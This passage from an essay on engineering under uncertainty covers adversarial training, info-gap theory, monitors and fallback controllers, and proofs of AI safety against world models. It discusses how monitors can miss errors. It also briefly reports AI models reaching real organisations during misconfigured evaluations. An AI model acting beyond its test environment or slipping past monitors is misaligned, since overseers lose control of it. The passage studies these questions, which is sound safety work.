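Training the network against changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel gave strong protection against those changes, but none against changes limited only in their total size. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7. Most pixels in these images are fully black or fully white, so a change of up to 0.3 rarely crossed a threshold. An attacker limited to a total change of 10 can cross the thresholds by changing a few pixels by much more than 0.3.

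The thresholds also made one kind of test misleading. Many attack programs follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but below a threshold the loss hardly changes, so the gradient gives no useful direction. Under a gradient attack with a limited total change, the network kept an accuracy of 66.9 percent, against 13.0 percent for an untrained defence. This result wrongly suggests that the protection carried over, because an attack that does not use gradients reduced the network's accuracy to 15.0 percent. The same attack left the undefended network at 72.1 percent, so the training had made the network much more vulnerable to it.

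Training on more kinds of change helped. When the attacker could pick the most harmful kind for each image, the network trained on all three was right 52.4 percent of the time, and no network trained on a single kind exceeded 6.8 percent. But under changes to each pixel, the network trained on all three was 19 percentage points less accurate than the network trained only on those changes.

In some problems no training method can avoid the conflict. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for two classes, 1 and −1, with one strong feature that usually equals the class and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. One attack shifts every feature a little, which reverses all the weak ones, and the other makes one large change, which reverses the strong one. An example of class 1 after the first attack looks exactly like an example of class −1 after the second, because both have a strong feature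 typical of class 1 and weak features typical of class −1. A classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

The proof applies only when the changes are large enough to reverse the features. With smaller changes, a classifier might resist both attackers. Training against one kind of change can also give some protection against another. On CIFAR-10 photographs, training against changes to each pixel raised accuracy from 0 to 16.4 percent under attacks that limit the total change.

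Even a complete list of single errors can leave out their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on images of digits with small changes to each pixel and on images of digits slightly rotated or moved. It classified 83.8 percent of the images correctly when an attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but only 62.6 percent when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

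### Info-gap theory

A designer can avoid choosing the size of a set by asking how large an error the system can tolerate. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, surrounds the best estimate of an unknown quantity with nested sets U(α), which grow without limit as α increases. The robustness of a design is the largest α for which even the worst performance in U(α) meets a stated requirement. For the anti-lock car, with a limit of 35 m and α as the error in the friction, this is the familiar margin of 0.12. Ben-Haim says the method is not an ordinary worst-case analysis, because α has no upper limit and so there is no worst case.

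His main example is a beam that is fixed to a wall at one end and carries an even load along its length. The designer has a fixed amount of material and chooses the thickness at each point. The best shape tapers in a straight line to nothing at the free end, which makes the greatest stress equal everywhere. Let σ* be this stress under the expected load φ, measured per metre, and let σ_c be the highest stress the designer will accept. Ben-Haim's formula for the robustness of the tapered beam then simplifies to

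α = φ(σ_c/σ* − 1).

A designer who insists on the lowest possible stress sets σ_c equal to σ* and has no robustness, since the slightest extra load breaks the requirement. If she accepts 20 percent more stress, the beam tolerates 20 percent more load at every point. Ben-Haim concludes that designers should settle for good enough performance and maximise robustness. In this example, though, the same tapered beam is best by both standards, so following his advice changes only the requirement.

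Critics answer that the method still searches outwards from the initial estimate, which may be far from the truth. Suppose a farmer expects 500 mm of rain. Wheat grows well with 400 to 700 mm and millet with 250 to 550 mm, so wheat tolerates an error of 100 mm and millet only 50 mm. The farmer therefore plants wheat, but only 300 mm falls and the wheat fails, whereas millet would have survived. If the estimate had been 420 mm, the method would have favoured millet, which would have tolerated an error of 130 mm, compared with 20 mm for wheat. The method is therefore most useful when the estimate is roughly right, but it gives no way to check that.

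The designer also has to choose the shape of the sets. Ben-Haim's sets for the beam limit the error in the load per metre at each point, so the load from a small weight hung from the free end lies outside all but the very largest sets. If that weight is 1 percent of the total expected load, his stress formula gives an increase of more than 20 percent throughout the last tenth of the beam, where it is thinnest. The weight can therefore cause a beam to fail even if the beam tolerates 20 percent more load at every point.

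### Detection, adaptation and fallback

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich distinguishes *known unknowns*, the uncertainties that a model represents, from *unknown unknowns*, which it leaves out. Even a large uncertainty set covers only known unknowns. To cope with unknown unknowns, engineers can watch the running system for signs that the model is wrong, update the model, or switch to a backup.

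*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends monitoring AI systems in this way. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and raises an alarm when they disagree. It can detect an error without identifying the cause, but only if the error affects the observations early enough. A small shift in an average can take hundreds of readings to show, as it would with the fuel price. Feedback can hide an error almost completely, as it did with the runaway motor, and a machine that can break permanently at any step may give no sign beforehand.

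A program can adapt only if some version of its model fits reality and the world changes more slowly than the program learns. A Bayesian program can consider many theories at once, which turns some unknown unknowns into known unknowns. But it divides all of its probability among the theories on its list, so a missing theory gets none, whatever data the program observes.

A fallback can work without a diagnosis of the error or a better model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by one of the Dalrymple paper's co-authors, describes the black-box simplex architecture, which has two controllers. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler one could still bring it back to safety after the next few steps. Otherwise the simpler one takes over. Nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe, only that the system stays recoverable.

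Recoverability also depends on a model. For the car, the simple controller could take over and brake fully when the distance to the obstacle falls to the stopping distance. If its designers assume a friction coefficient of 0.7, it brakes with 29.1 m left. On a road with a coefficient of 0.5, the car needs 40.8 m to stop, so it crashes. If they assume only that the coefficient is at least 0.5, it brakes with 40.8 m left and stops in time on both roads, but it interrupts the main controller more often.

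The backup must also not fail together with the main system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual probabilities. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail once in a million. But if a tenth of the main system's failures have a cause, such as a dirty sensor, that also disables the backup, both fail about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often.

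### Proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that AI systems are safe, or at least proving limits on the probability of harm. The proof relies on a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it.

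The proof covers only what follows from the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At the lowest level there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. The next levels are trained simulators that nobody can interpret, then models audited by experts, then models verified against the laws of physics. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world. That would end the regress, but without a world model a specification can only concern the system's inputs and outputs, not what happens to people as a result.

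Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used tool for testing software, applies the regress objection to this proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. The paper itself reports evidence for his concern, since attackers have exploited physical properties of hardware to break into systems whose software had been formally verified.

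Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000. To guarantee 99 percent over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. This is one reason they suggest that operators deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before continuing. But someone has to estimate ε, and the estimate can be wrong for reasons nobody thought of.

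Their second answer is that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because feedback lets a controller reach its goal with a poor model, as in the motor examples, and a planner needs accuracy only along its chosen path, whereas a verifier needs it for everything that might happen.

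The third answer is the strongest. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. Testing relies on assumptions too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help. This is good evidence about its safety only if later traffic resembles the test traffic, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so an assumption about the test environment had failed.

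*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* develops the first answer further, arguing that a world model does not have to be exact as long as everything it states is true. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 will not melt. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so the model can contain a set of possible human actions, and the verifier has to check them all. This is the minimax approach again, and it has the same drawback. The larger the set, the more harmless actions the verifier will reject.

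Hatfield-Dodds considers it hopeless to prove that a synthetic DNA sequence is safe for humans, because biologists do not know what much of our own genetic material does. The post replies that we could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a human body. It would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could bind to proteins on the surface of a human cell and help the virus enter. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the post concedes that the wider system of biological defences it describes is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

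AI may make the proofs much easier to produce. The post reports that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. But a critic quoted in the post objects that the hardest parts are the world model and the specification, which come before the proof. The post predicts that AI will help with those too, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for counterexamples, while human experts stay in charge of the result.

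Dietterich, whom the post also quotes, doubts that anyone can prove safety in an open world, since this would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know. The post similarly calls the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, but recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.
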